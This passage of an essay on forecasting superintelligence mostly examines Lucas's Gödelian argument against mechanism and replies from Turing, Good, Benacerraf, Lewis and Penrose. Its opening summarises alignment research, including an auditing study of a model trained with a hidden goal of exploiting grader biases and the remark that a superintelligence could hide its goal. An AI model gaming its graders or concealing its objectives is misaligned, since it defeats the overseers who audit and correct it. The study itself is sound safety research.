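Recent experiments on language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, have produced evidence on both sides. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. A single function fit the answers of larger models better, and those models also had fewer circular preferences like the one about the three cities. This is roughly what Omohundro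 expected, although the models became more consistent through ordinary training rather than by redesigning themselves. But a model's answers about imaginary choices may not match its behaviour when it is given a real task.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sleight and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks many times and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied between runs. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would keep making the same kind of error. They found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that varied. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and in several experiments they were less so. The measure covers only failures, so a model that succeeded nearly every time could still be rated incoherent because its few mistakes varied. But if a superintelligence's most important mistakes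 varied in this way, knowing its goal wouldn't help anyone predict them.

A consistent goal might also be hard to discover. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from 2025, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal. It tried to get high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting their known biases, whether or not its answers were good. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three of them identified it by examining the model's training data, internal workings and responses to unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. So people can sometimes discover an AI's goal, given enough access. But this model was much less capable than its investigators, who knew there might be something to find, and a superintelligence with a reason to hide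 its goal would be much harder to investigate.

Müller and Cannon objected in 2021 that the usual argument for danger from AI relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". It can mean skill at finding means to a fixed end, or a more general ability, which could include judging whether the end is worth pursuing. A machine that could make that judgment might change its goal, so even a correct answer about its goal might go out of date. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, concludes that the argument survives the objection.

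Bostrom's reasoning about stable goals suggests how a self-improving intelligence could stay predictable. A chess robot may be able to consider giving up chess, but it will reject the idea if it judges it by how much chess would result. People don't always decide this way. Bostrom observes that someone who doesn't particularly like children may still decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. A forecaster would need to know what a superintelligence wanted at the start and whether it could make a decision that it expected to change its values.

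## Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Vinge and his critics of 1998 mostly assumed that a machine could equal a human mind, but the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could prove that no machine ever would. He read his argument to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959, as he recalls in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (Lucas, 2003), and published it in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 1961). *Minds, Machines and Gödel* is mostly about logic, but it also considers a machine that keeps strengthening itself, and another so complicated that nobody could predict it even in principle.

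### A sentence that its own system cannot prove

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Applying the rules takes no judgment, so a clerk or a computer can check any proof line by line. One simple system for arithmetic has a symbol for zero and a mark, ′, meaning "the next number after", so that 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts by substituting 0′ for x and 0 for y in the second axiom, which gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The part in brackets equals 0′ by the first axiom, so the right-hand side is 0′′, which is 2.

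A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Suppose a system proves both A and not-A. From A you can derive "A or B", where B is any statement, and since not-A rules out A, B follows. An inconsistent system therefore proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. In 1928 the mathematician David Hilbert assumed that the standard systems for arithmetic were complete. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (Gödel, 1931), the logician Kurt Gödel proved that they are incomplete.

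Gödel began by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave each symbol a number. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as powers of the first three primes gives the formula's code, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A whole number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone given 90 can recover the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a code number too. "m is the code of a proof of the formula with code n" is then a claim about two numbers that anyone can check by calculation.

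Gödel could now build a formula that refers to itself without using a word like "this". Take the following formula, in which x stands for a number still to be filled in:

*No number is the code of a proof of the formula you get by putting x into formula number x.*

This formula has its own code number, a. Replacing x with a in the formula gives a sentence about the result of that same replacement, so the sentence is about itself. Logicians call it the system's Gödel sentence, G.

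People often paraphrase G as "This sentence is unprovable in the system". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against taking this paraphrase too literally. G is a statement about numbers, and the system proves only that G is true if and only if G has no proof.

Suppose the system could prove G. The proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. It would then have proved that such a number exists, which is the negation of G, as well as G itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, so no number codes a proof of G. Since G is the statement that no such number exists, G is true.

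With a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, the system can't prove G false either. This is the first incompleteness theorem, and it holds for every consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. A system with addition alone can be complete. Another system could still prove G, for example by having it as an axiom.

The second theorem comes from applying this reasoning inside the system. We have just argued that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove that conditional statement too. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent system can't do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A proof from outside the system is still possible. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of the standard system for arithmetic using a principle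 that the system itself can't prove.

### From machines to minds

Lucas's target was mechanism, the thesis that the mind works as a machine does, so that some computer program could do all that it does. His argument goes like this:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has only a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions.
2. Anyone with enough time and paper could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules. The machine therefore corresponds to a formal system, and the statements it produces as true are that system's theorems.
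3. A machine that modelled the mind would have to be able to do simple arithmetic, because people can. It would also have to be consistent, because people don't assert just anything.
4. By Gödel's theorem, there is a Gödel sentence that this machine can't produce as true.
5. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
6. The person can do something that the machine can't, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

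Most critics reject Lucas's claim that a person can always see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true, because the person would have to know that the machine is consistent.

Lucas also applied his argument to machines that behave randomly. A machine might choose its next step by counting how many radium atoms had decayed in a container during the past half-minute. But it would have to choose among valid steps, such as proving one theorem of Euclid rather than another, because otherwise it would soon contradict itself. Nobody could predict which theorem would come next, but everything the machine could prove would still belong to one formal system, so Gödel's theorem would apply to it.

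According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas's argument would, if correct, refute the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as humans. Lucas never denied that machines would outdo people in many ways, and he admitted that the question on which they fail is "niggling, even trivial". He wanted only to show that minds and machines are different, and one small difference is enough for that.

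If Lucas was right, nobody could build Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would surpass people in all intellectual activities. People could still build a superintelligence that far exceeded the best humans in nearly all of those activities. It couldn't prove its own Gödel sentence, but that wouldn't stop it from designing better computers than any human engineer.

### Why the mechanist has to move first

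Another machine can easily prove any particular Gödel sentence if it has that sentence as an axiom. The British mathematician Alan Turing had already used this fact against arguments like Lucas's in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He allowed that someone who defeats a machine in this way may feel superior to it, but called the victory a "petty triumph" over one machine. He wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but there might be other machines cleverer still.

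Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat every machine at once. He compared the dispute to a game. The mechanist goes first and names one definite machine that is supposed to do everything a mind can do. Lucas then looks for something a mind can do that the machine can't. If he finds it, the mechanist may modify the machine, and Lucas gets another turn. The mechanist wins by naming a machine in which Lucas can find no fault. Lucas thought this could never happen, because he could always answer with the Gödel sentence of whichever machine the mechanist named.

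Lucas's argument requires the mechanist to specify a machine before Lucas names a truth it can't prove. If Lucas had to go first, the mechanist could choose a machine with that truth among its axioms. Lucas compares this to the whole numbers, where every number has a greater one but no number is greater than all the others. Similarly, every consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a Gödel sentence it can't prove, but no single Gödel sentence is unprovable by every such machine.

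Requiring the mechanist to specify a machine first isn't entirely fair, since a mind could be a machine even if nobody could write out its program.

### A machine that adds its own Gödel sentences

The mechanist's best reply is probably to propose a machine that modifies itself. Gödel's method is mechanical, so a program can work out a system's Gödel sentence from a description of the system. Suppose the first machine is M₀ and its Gödel sentence is G₀. Adding G₀ to M₀'s axioms produces a stronger machine, M₁, with a new Gödel sentence, G₁. Adding G₁ produces M₂. Lucas imagined building this procedure into the machine as a "Gödelizing operator", which would go on adding sentences without end. This would be a form of recursive self-improvement confined to arithmetic.

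According to the logician Torkel Franzén, the idea arose when Gödel's theorem first appeared and still occurs to many non-specialists who think about the theorem.

A machine with the operator has the whole list G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on among its axioms. A formal system can have infinitely many axioms, as the standard system for arithmetic does, as long as some mechanical rule determines what they are. The operator is such a rule, so the machine that contains it still corresponds to a formal system, and that system has its own Gödel sentence, H. The machine can prove everything on the list but can't prove H, so H isn't on the list.

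Lucas later described the step to H as a move from ω, the first position after all the finite ones, to ω + 1. The mechanist can add H and carry on, or give the machine a more powerful operator that adds many such sentences at once, but each new machine has its own unprovable sentence.

Turing explored the same process more than twenty years before Lucas, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (Turing, 1939). He asked whether the successive systems would eventually prove every truth of a certain kind if one continued far enough past ω. In one version they would, but he called the result "of no value". To continue past ω, somebody has to choose formulas that stand for the later positions and recognise that they do. Turing saw that a suitable choice could amount to assuming the theorem one wanted to prove. He regarded recognising such formulas as intuition, and only the steps that followed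 as mechanical.

In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman found a stronger way of extending the systems, one that covers every truth of arithmetic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* describes. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem because no program can make all the right choices along the way. Such a program would amount to a single formal system that proved every truth of arithmetic, which Gödel showed is impossible.

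A machine might also gain axioms by guessing. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would provisionally accept an unproved conjecture, such as Goldbach's claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and drop it if it led to a contradiction. Lucas pointed out that this machine might accept the negation of its Gödel sentence. That negation is false but never produces a contradiction, so the machine would keep it forever. To avoid such mistakes, the machine would need a rule for choosing its guesses, and Lucas thought he could then apply Gödel's method to the rule. This is less clear than he supposed, because the method needs a program that lists everything the machine permanently accepts, and there may be no such program for a machine that can drop statements it has accepted.

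The machine with the operator fails for a reason that applies to many self-improving programs. Turing noticed that the idea of a learning machine sounds paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should never change. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules and leaves the basic ones fixed, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. If a program rewrites itself and takes in nothing from outside, its original version already determines everything it will ever prove. Logically, the program and all its later versions are one machine. An AI that reads books or talks to mathematicians is different, because it could pick up an axiom that its original program would never have produced.

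Lucas also argued that a machine can't take its own performance into account without becoming a different machine, "the old machine with a 'new part' added", while a conscious mind can reflect on itself without an extra part. Gödel's theorem doesn't show this difference. When a student learns a new theorem, her brain changes too, but nobody says that another mind has replaced her. If we judge machines by the same standard, the machine with the operator stays the same machine throughout, and its unprovable sentence results from its fixed rule.

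None of this puts a ceiling on improvement, because each machine in the sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, … proves more than the one before. But the second theorem limits how a self-improving machine could check its work. Suppose a machine builds a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is consistent. If the successor can prove everything the original can, this proof would also establish that the original is consistent, which the original can't prove unless it is inconsistent. A consistent machine would therefore have to accept something weaker than proof. Lucas thought people were already in this position, and that informal arguments gave them good reason to trust their own consistency.

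### Turing's pile and Lucas's answer

Near the end of his paper, Lucas takes up a comparison Turing made in reply to Ada Lovelace. She had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing wrote that on this view, a machine given an idea responds for a while and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

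He then suggested comparing the machine to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters the pile can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Suppose each neutron leads to 0.9 new ones on average. After 50 generations the expected number is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the disturbance dies away. In a larger pile, fewer neutrons escape before they hit an atom, so the average is higher. If it is 1.1, the expected number after 50 generations is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and it keeps growing. At the critical size, the average is exactly one.

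Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, which he called supercritical, an idea can grow into a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He didn't claim to have shown that it could, and described such comparisons as "recitations tending to produce belief".

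Turing's chain reaction resembles the intelligence explosion that Good proposed fifteen years later, because both grow if each step produces enough of the next. But Turing was describing ideas multiplying inside one machine, while Good was describing machines designing better machines.

Lucas took Turing to mean that a sufficiently complex machine would differ in kind from simpler ones. He thought this sounded implausible, but allowed that such a machine might become unpredictable, even in principle, and do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. Then, he wrote, "it would cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". The phrase is a joke about Acts of Parliament, which define their own terms. The engineers would have created a mind, as parents do, but with valves and relays.

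By Gödel's theorem, any consistent system that does arithmetic by fixed rules has a true sentence it can't prove. So if engineers built a machine that correctly answered whether every such sentence is true, it couldn't be working by fixed rules.

The rest of Lucas's argument depends on how he defines a machine. He calls something a machine only if the workings of its parts explain the workings of the whole. Each part must either do what its construction and initial state determine, or choose at random from a definite list of operations. Anything that passed his test would therefore not count as a machine, so no engineer could refute him by building something that passed. Lucas acknowledged this, and wrote that his thesis was becoming less a mathematical discovery than a matter of "conceptual analysis". But he therefore hadn't ruled out an artificial mind that could do everything a human mind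 can, and whether he would have called it a machine matters little for forecasting what it would do.

Neither writer gives a reason to think that complexity alone could make a machine unpredictable in principle. Turing's passage about the pile doesn't mention unpredictability, which Lucas added. If an engineer connected a billion relays, each following its rule, you could work out the state of the whole at each moment from its state the moment before, just as you could with ten relays, although it would take far longer. The pile doesn't support Lucas's claim either, because neutrons obey the same laws above the critical size as below it, and physicists can calculate that size.

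It is easy to build a machine whose behaviour is hard to predict in practice. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. If you gave it a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. But anyone who had the program could find the answer by working through it.

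| System | Could someone with a full description and unlimited time predict it? | Does Lucas count it as a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's Manchester program | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| A machine that chooses at random among valid steps | Only the range of things it might do | Yes |
| A system whose parts don't determine what the whole can do | No | No |

Lucas counts the random machine as a machine, although nobody could predict its choices even in principle, so unpredictability can't be what turns a machine into a mind. He needs the stronger condition that nobody could tell even the limits of what the system could do. Ordinary computer programs don't meet this condition, because they either follow their instructions exactly or choose at random among options that the instructions allow. They are therefore machines in his sense, however much they surprise the people who wrote them.

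Turing said that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought the belief that machines can't surprise us came from a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians. They assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Turing's work on programs that never stop helps to answer a separate question, which is whether a forecaster could work out the consequences of a program faster than by running it.

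Even if Lucas was right and engineers one day build a mind that no set of rules can capture, its behaviour might still be partly predictable. Lucas believed that no set of rules can capture human minds either, and people still forecast a good deal of what other people do. Turing similarly expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

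## Why most critics reject the argument from Gödel

Few logicians accept Lucas's argument that no machine can do everything a human mind does. The logician Roman Kossak wrote in 2020 that the logic community had rejected both it and a later version by the physicist Roger Penrose after a thorough analysis. The critics have never agreed on where Lucas's argument goes wrong, and Lucas took some comfort from this. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, a 1990 talk, he observed that each critic attacked a different point, accepted the points that others had attacked, and hoped that his own objection would be fatal.

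Almost all of the objections concern how Lucas could know something that his argument requires him to know, such as whether a machine is consistent. Many of the critics' papers date from the 1960s, and the journal *Etica & Politica* reprinted them together in 2003.

### Whether anyone can know that the machine is consistent

In *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas, 2003), a talk from 1996, Lucas recalls first putting his argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam objected that nobody can know a machine's Gödel sentence is true without knowing that the machine is consistent, since an inconsistent machine proves every sentence, true or false. Anyone who studies the program can work out that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To outdo the machine, a person has to know that it is consistent.

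It can be very hard to know whether a machine is consistent. For example, a machine's axioms might be those of standard arithmetic plus Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and the machine can find it by calculation and so prove a contradiction. If the conjecture is true, the machine is consistent. So nobody can know that this machine is consistent without knowing that the conjecture is true, and understanding Gödel's theorem doesn't help with that.

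Lucas answered that the mechanist would supply the missing premise, because he has to vouch for his machine's consistency. If he can't, Lucas argued, the machine isn't a plausible model of a mind, because an inconsistent machine will assert anything and people won't. If he can, Lucas knows that the machine is consistent and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true, which the machine can't prove.

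In *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003), first published in 1968, Lucas reduced the test to asking the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent. If the answer is no, then because an inconsistent machine could prove every sentence, the machine must be consistent and its Gödel sentence true.

A mechanist might have good evidence from brain science that some program would match a person's behaviour, but be unable to tell whether that program ever contradicts itself. Lucas thought that such a mechanist hadn't done the necessary work. For the machine that assumes Goldbach's conjecture, though, that work would include proving the conjecture.

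Even when the mechanist tells Lucas that the machine is consistent, the contest isn't quite fair, because the machine lacks this information. If it were added to the machine as a new axiom, the machine could prove its old Gödel sentence just as Lucas does. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis drew a similar distinction between the arithmetic Lucas would ordinarily produce and the arithmetic he would produce when accused of being a particular machine. A machine's output can also depend on such an accusation, so a fair comparison would put the same accusation to both. Lucas replied that he could in principle calculate a Gödel sentence for any given machine. He could, but so could a computer, and he would still have to know that the sentence is true.

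Lucas also thought that people could know themselves to be consistent. He admitted that they contradict themselves but called their contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People drop a contradiction when they notice it, and they don't go on to believe everything.

The history of logic suggests that a person can be selective about what she asserts, and correct her mistakes when she finds them, while still following inconsistent rules. Gottlob Frege built a system to give arithmetic a secure foundation, and in June 1902 he learned from a letter by Bertrand Russell that its axioms led to a contradiction. Until then he had drawn sensible conclusions from those axioms, not absurd ones such as 0 = 1, and he would presumably have continued if Russell hadn't written. The logician Martin Davis named Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine among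 others who had proposed serious systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

Lucas conceded that his argument "can avail us nothing" against someone who thinks that human reasoning is fundamentally inconsistent. He thought such a person had given up on rational argument, and so couldn't argue for mechanism either. That doesn't seem to follow. An engineer can design a safe bridge using mathematics that contains an undiscovered contradiction, as long as the contradiction doesn't affect her calculations. And in "paraconsistent" logics, a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement.

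### A machine that cannot find out which machine it is

Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher at Princeton, tried to turn Lucas's reasoning into a strict proof and see what followed from it. He presented the result in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 2003), first published in 1967. His proof concerns a person, here called Alice, and a machine, W. It makes three assumptions:

- Alice can prove that W is able to do basic arithmetic.
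- Alice can prove that she can prove everything W can.
- W can prove everything that Alice can, and everything that follows logically from it.

A contradiction then follows in six steps:

1. Whatever Alice can prove is true, so the things she can prove are consistent with one another.
2. Alice can follow step 1, so she can prove that she is consistent.
3. She can also prove that W's theorems are among the things she can prove, so she can prove that W is consistent.
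4. W can prove everything Alice can, so W can prove that W is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, W must then be inconsistent.
6. But W's theorems are among the things Alice can prove, which are consistent.

At least one assumption must therefore be false. Lucas would reject the assumption that W can prove everything Alice can. But Alice may instead be unable to prove that she can prove everything W can, perhaps because W's program is too complicated for her to understand. She could then be a machine, even W, without being able to identify herself as W. Benacerraf concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

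Some mechanists say that a person is a machine but, when asked which machine, answer only that it is that person. Lucas thought this made mechanism empty. But a scientist could have good evidence that brains obey physical laws that a computer can simulate, and that would be a substantial discovery even if nobody ever wrote the program for a particular brain.

Lucas also objected that the position of Benacerraf's mechanist is omega-inconsistent. A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves, of each number in turn, that it doesn't have the property. Every program has a code number. The mechanist holds that one of these numbers belongs to Alice's program, while Lucas thinks he can show, for each number, that it doesn't. If Lucas could do that, the mechanist would be in trouble. But he can show it only for machines that he knows to be consistent,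 or that the mechanist vouches for. Benacerraf argues that Alice may lack this knowledge about the machine that she is.

People can also be unable to consistently assert a truth that others can see, a limit Lucas thought peculiar to machines. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. So he can't consistently assert it, which makes it true, and everyone else can say so. Whiteley's sentence isn't a statement of arithmetic, so the comparison with Gödel's is loose, but it shows that someone can be unable to assert a truth without being a different kind of thing from the people who can.

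### One theorem for every machine

Lewis thought that other critics had missed something true in Lucas's argument. In his 1969 paper *Lucas against Mechanism* (Lewis, 2003), he added a rule to the Peano axioms, the usual axioms of arithmetic. If you already accept every sentence a machine outputs, the rule lets you infer that those sentences are consistent. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, because true sentences can't contradict one another. Lewis called everything that follows from the axioms by ordinary logic and this rule "Lucas arithmetic".

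No machine can produce exactly the theorems of Lucas arithmetic. If one did, the rule would apply to its output, so a statement that its output is consistent would be one of the theorems. By Gödel's second theorem, Lucas arithmetic would then be inconsistent, and some of the Peano axioms would have to be false. So if Lucas can produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he isn't a machine.

Lewis saw no reason to believe that Lucas can recognise every theorem of Lucas arithmetic. Some proofs in that system are infinitely long, because one of its inference rules can require infinitely many premises, and nobody can write out such a proof or check it line by line. Even in a finite proof, checking that the rule has been used correctly means deciding whether a given set of sentences is the whole output of a given machine. A general method for deciding that could also decide whether any given program will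 eventually stop, which no general method can do. Lucas can justifiably go beyond the Peano axioms, but there may be theorems of Lucas arithmetic that he can never recognise, in which case his output might still be that of some machine.

In *Lucas against Mechanism: a rejoinder*, which dates from 1970, Lucas (2003) answered that he doesn't need the whole of Lucas arithmetic, only one theorem for each machine the mechanist names that he can see to be true and the machine can't prove. One theorem per machine would be enough, but the mechanist can name any machine, and each may require a different theorem. Lucas therefore needs some reason to think that he will always find the right one.

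### Good's reply and the names of the ordinals

I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, was also one of Lucas's critics. He first answered Lucas in *New Scientist* in 1965, the year he published his paper on ultraintelligent machines. He felt that a metaphysical argument could sometimes prove a mathematical result, but not the other way round, so he was sure that Lucas's argument had a loophole. In his first attempt to find it, he wrongly assumed that a computer's finite internal memory would limit how far it could extend its own axioms. He later explained that a computer with an unlimited tape to write on needs only one binary digit of internal memory, though it would be intolerably slow.

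Good tried again in *Human and Machine Logic* (Good, 2003), originally from 1967. He imagined a person playing a game of one-upmanship against a computer. Whatever program the computer runs, the person can print a Gödel sentence that the program will never print. But Good called this victory "a hollow one", because a second computer that ran Gödel's method could replace the person, and the first computer could run a Gödelizing operator like the one Lucas had considered. Good concluded that anyone defending the mind's superiority would have to base the case on counting beyond infinity.

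It is simplest to follow this using statements of consistency, which work as well as Gödel sentences. Let T(0) be the standard system for arithmetic, and extend it like this:

- T(1) is T(0) plus the axiom "T(0) is consistent".
- T(2) is T(1) plus the axiom "T(1) is consistent", and so on for every whole number.
- T(ω) contains all the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and the rest.
- T(ω + 1) is T(ω) plus the axiom "T(ω) is consistent".

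T(ω) has infinitely many extra axioms, but it still can't prove its own consistency. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms, all of which belong to some earlier system, say T(57). If T(ω) could prove its own consistency, then T(57) could prove that T(ω) is consistent. T(57) could then also prove its own consistency, since it is part of T(ω), and Gödel's second theorem rules that out.

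The process continues through T(ω + 2) and T(ω + 3) to T(2ω), which combines all of these systems, and later to T(ω²) and far beyond. The numbers for these positions are called ordinals. Good explained them with a line of gods, each made by the next. Zeus number ω is above an infinite series of Zeuses, and he also needs a maker, Zeus number ω + 1.

A computer can use one of these systems only if a program lists its axioms, and writing that program requires a finite name for the system's ordinal. Names such as ω² + 5 are easy to build from ω and the whole numbers by adding, multiplying and taking powers, but these names run out at ε₀, the first ordinal beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Mathematicians can use the name ε₀ to continue to ε₀ + 1, but the new names later run out too. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no program can produce names for all the ordinals that such a process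 might need.

Good accepted that people could reasonably call this way of counting creative, but he believed a sufficiently well-written program could count as far as any person. He thought it useless to object that somebody can always improve a given program, since "the process for improving programs can presumably be programmed also". If Lucas could describe how he improved the program, a programmer could write a program that did the same, and if he couldn't, he hadn't made a case. Good knew of only one reason to doubt that machines could reproduce human creativity, "the weak one that it has not yet been done".

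Lucas replied in *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder* (Lucas, 2003) that he was playing a matching game, though he agreed that a game of one-upmanship would end in a draw. He was asking only whether one specified machine was the equal of one particular person, regardless of how well another machine might do.

Good later argued in a two-page note, *Gödel's Theorem is a Red Herring*, that the real dispute was over ordinals. In a passage that *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* quotes, he demanded that Lucas prove, not just believe, that he personally could always make the improvement. But if Lucas gave such a proof, an engineer could use it to design a machine that always made the improvement too.

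Lucas answered that people don't need a method for naming ordinals. When the standard names run out, people invent new ones, "not according to some rule but by the exercise of ingenuity". He thought he could be confident of doing this without being able to prove it, much as a person who has learned a style of argument can apply it to new cases. He also thought the mechanist had the harder task, because he had to devise names for ever larger ordinals to keep his machine ahead. The mind only had to add the statement that the mechanist's latest system is consistent, which Lucas thought was always easy.

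The next step is easy to write down, but Turing's work on these sequences shows that it can be extremely hard to know whether that step is safe. Turing showed that the sequences can prove any true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one a computer can carry out. For each such statement, a suitably described version of T(ω + 1) is enough.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how this works. A program, L, lists the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on, but tests one more even number before each step. If L finds a counterexample to the conjecture, it adds the axiom "L is consistent", which is possible because a program can be written to refer to itself. So if the conjecture is false, L includes an axiom stating its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem L is inconsistent. T(0) is strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if L is consistent,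 then Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. Then L never finds a counterexample, so it lists exactly the axioms of T(ω). Adding the axiom "L is consistent" gives a valid version of T(ω + 1), which proves the conjecture in a few lines. But you can't use this proof to find out whether the conjecture is true. Before trusting the new axiom, you would have to know that L describes T(ω), which requires knowing that L never finds a counterexample.

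Feferman's sequences go further than Turing's because they use the principle, roughly, that if a system proves of each number separately that it has some property, then every number has it. But they have the same limitation, which is that nobody has a general way to recognise the right names. These theorems don't prove Good's belief that a program could get as far as any person, but they leave Lucas without a reason to think that human ingenuity would always be enough.

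### Penrose's version and Gödel's own conclusion

Penrose gave an argument quite like Lucas's in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and a more original one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He hoped that a mathematician could know a system to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths, without examining its program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the later argument, which runs roughly as follows:

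1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of a mathematician's powers of reasoning.
2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound. On this supposition, she therefore knows that F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption that she is F. She knows that F′ is sound as well, so she knows that its Gödel sentence is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But if she is F, then F′ can prove whatever she can work out from the supposition that she is F, including that sentence.
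6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her powers of reasoning.

This is an ingenious answer to Putnam, since the mathematician can rely on what she knows about herself instead of studying a huge program to find out whether it is consistent. Chalmers thought this was the weakest point, and argued that the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound leads by itself to a contradiction.

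Benacerraf had described a similar problem in an appendix to his 1967 paper. Consider the sentence "Alice cannot prove this sentence", and assume that whatever Alice can prove is true. If she could prove the sentence, it would be true, and then she couldn't prove it. So she can't prove it, which makes the sentence true. But Alice can follow this reasoning, and it looks like a proof of the sentence, so she can prove it after all. This contradiction arises without assuming that Alice is a machine. If the claim that she knows her own reasoning to be sound is already contradictory, then a contradiction in Penrose's argument doesn't show that she isn't a machine.

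Later work on formal theories of truth and proof has supported this diagnosis. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of Penrose's argument. It also describes a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only by relying on a feature the paper calls pathological.

Penrose's premise also looks doubtful as a description of mathematicians. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem contained a mistake that nobody exposed until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as "unassailably true". McDermott found this too vague, and it isn't obvious how a mathematician in 1885 would have known that Kempe's proof didn't qualify. Feferman found technical mistakes in Penrose's account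 of Gödel's theorem, and Penrose responded to him in 1996. Penrose also drew conclusions about physics, including that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny structures inside cells. Chalmers thought readers who rejected the argument from Gödel had little reason to accept these conclusions.

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a lecture on 26 December 1951. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some problems about whether equations have whole-number solutions are absolutely unsolvable.

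Suppose a machine can prove exactly the same mathematical statements as an ideal human mind, which has unlimited time and never makes a mistake. The machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can't prove it, so the ideal mind can't prove it either. The mind can't disprove it, because the mind never proves anything false. Whether the sentence is true is therefore a question no human could ever settle by proof. To reach Lucas's conclusion, you would have to show that no such questions exist.

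Commentators disagree about Gödel's private opinion. Lucas thought it clear that Gödel rejected the idea of absolutely unsolvable problems and so believed that minds surpass machines. Kossak writes that Gödel believed both halves of his "either… or" statement but couldn't see how to prove either one.

The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) made Gödel's reasoning precise in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. He took "the mind can be mechanized" to mean that an ideal human mind and some ideal finite machine would produce the same mathematics. A second paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, set out his formal system for reasoning about truth and what an ideal mind could prove. Gödel's "either… or" conclusion is a theorem of that system. Gödel's theorems therefore support a conclusion about minds and machines, but that conclusion leaves open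 whether the mind is a machine.

### What incompleteness means for self-improvement

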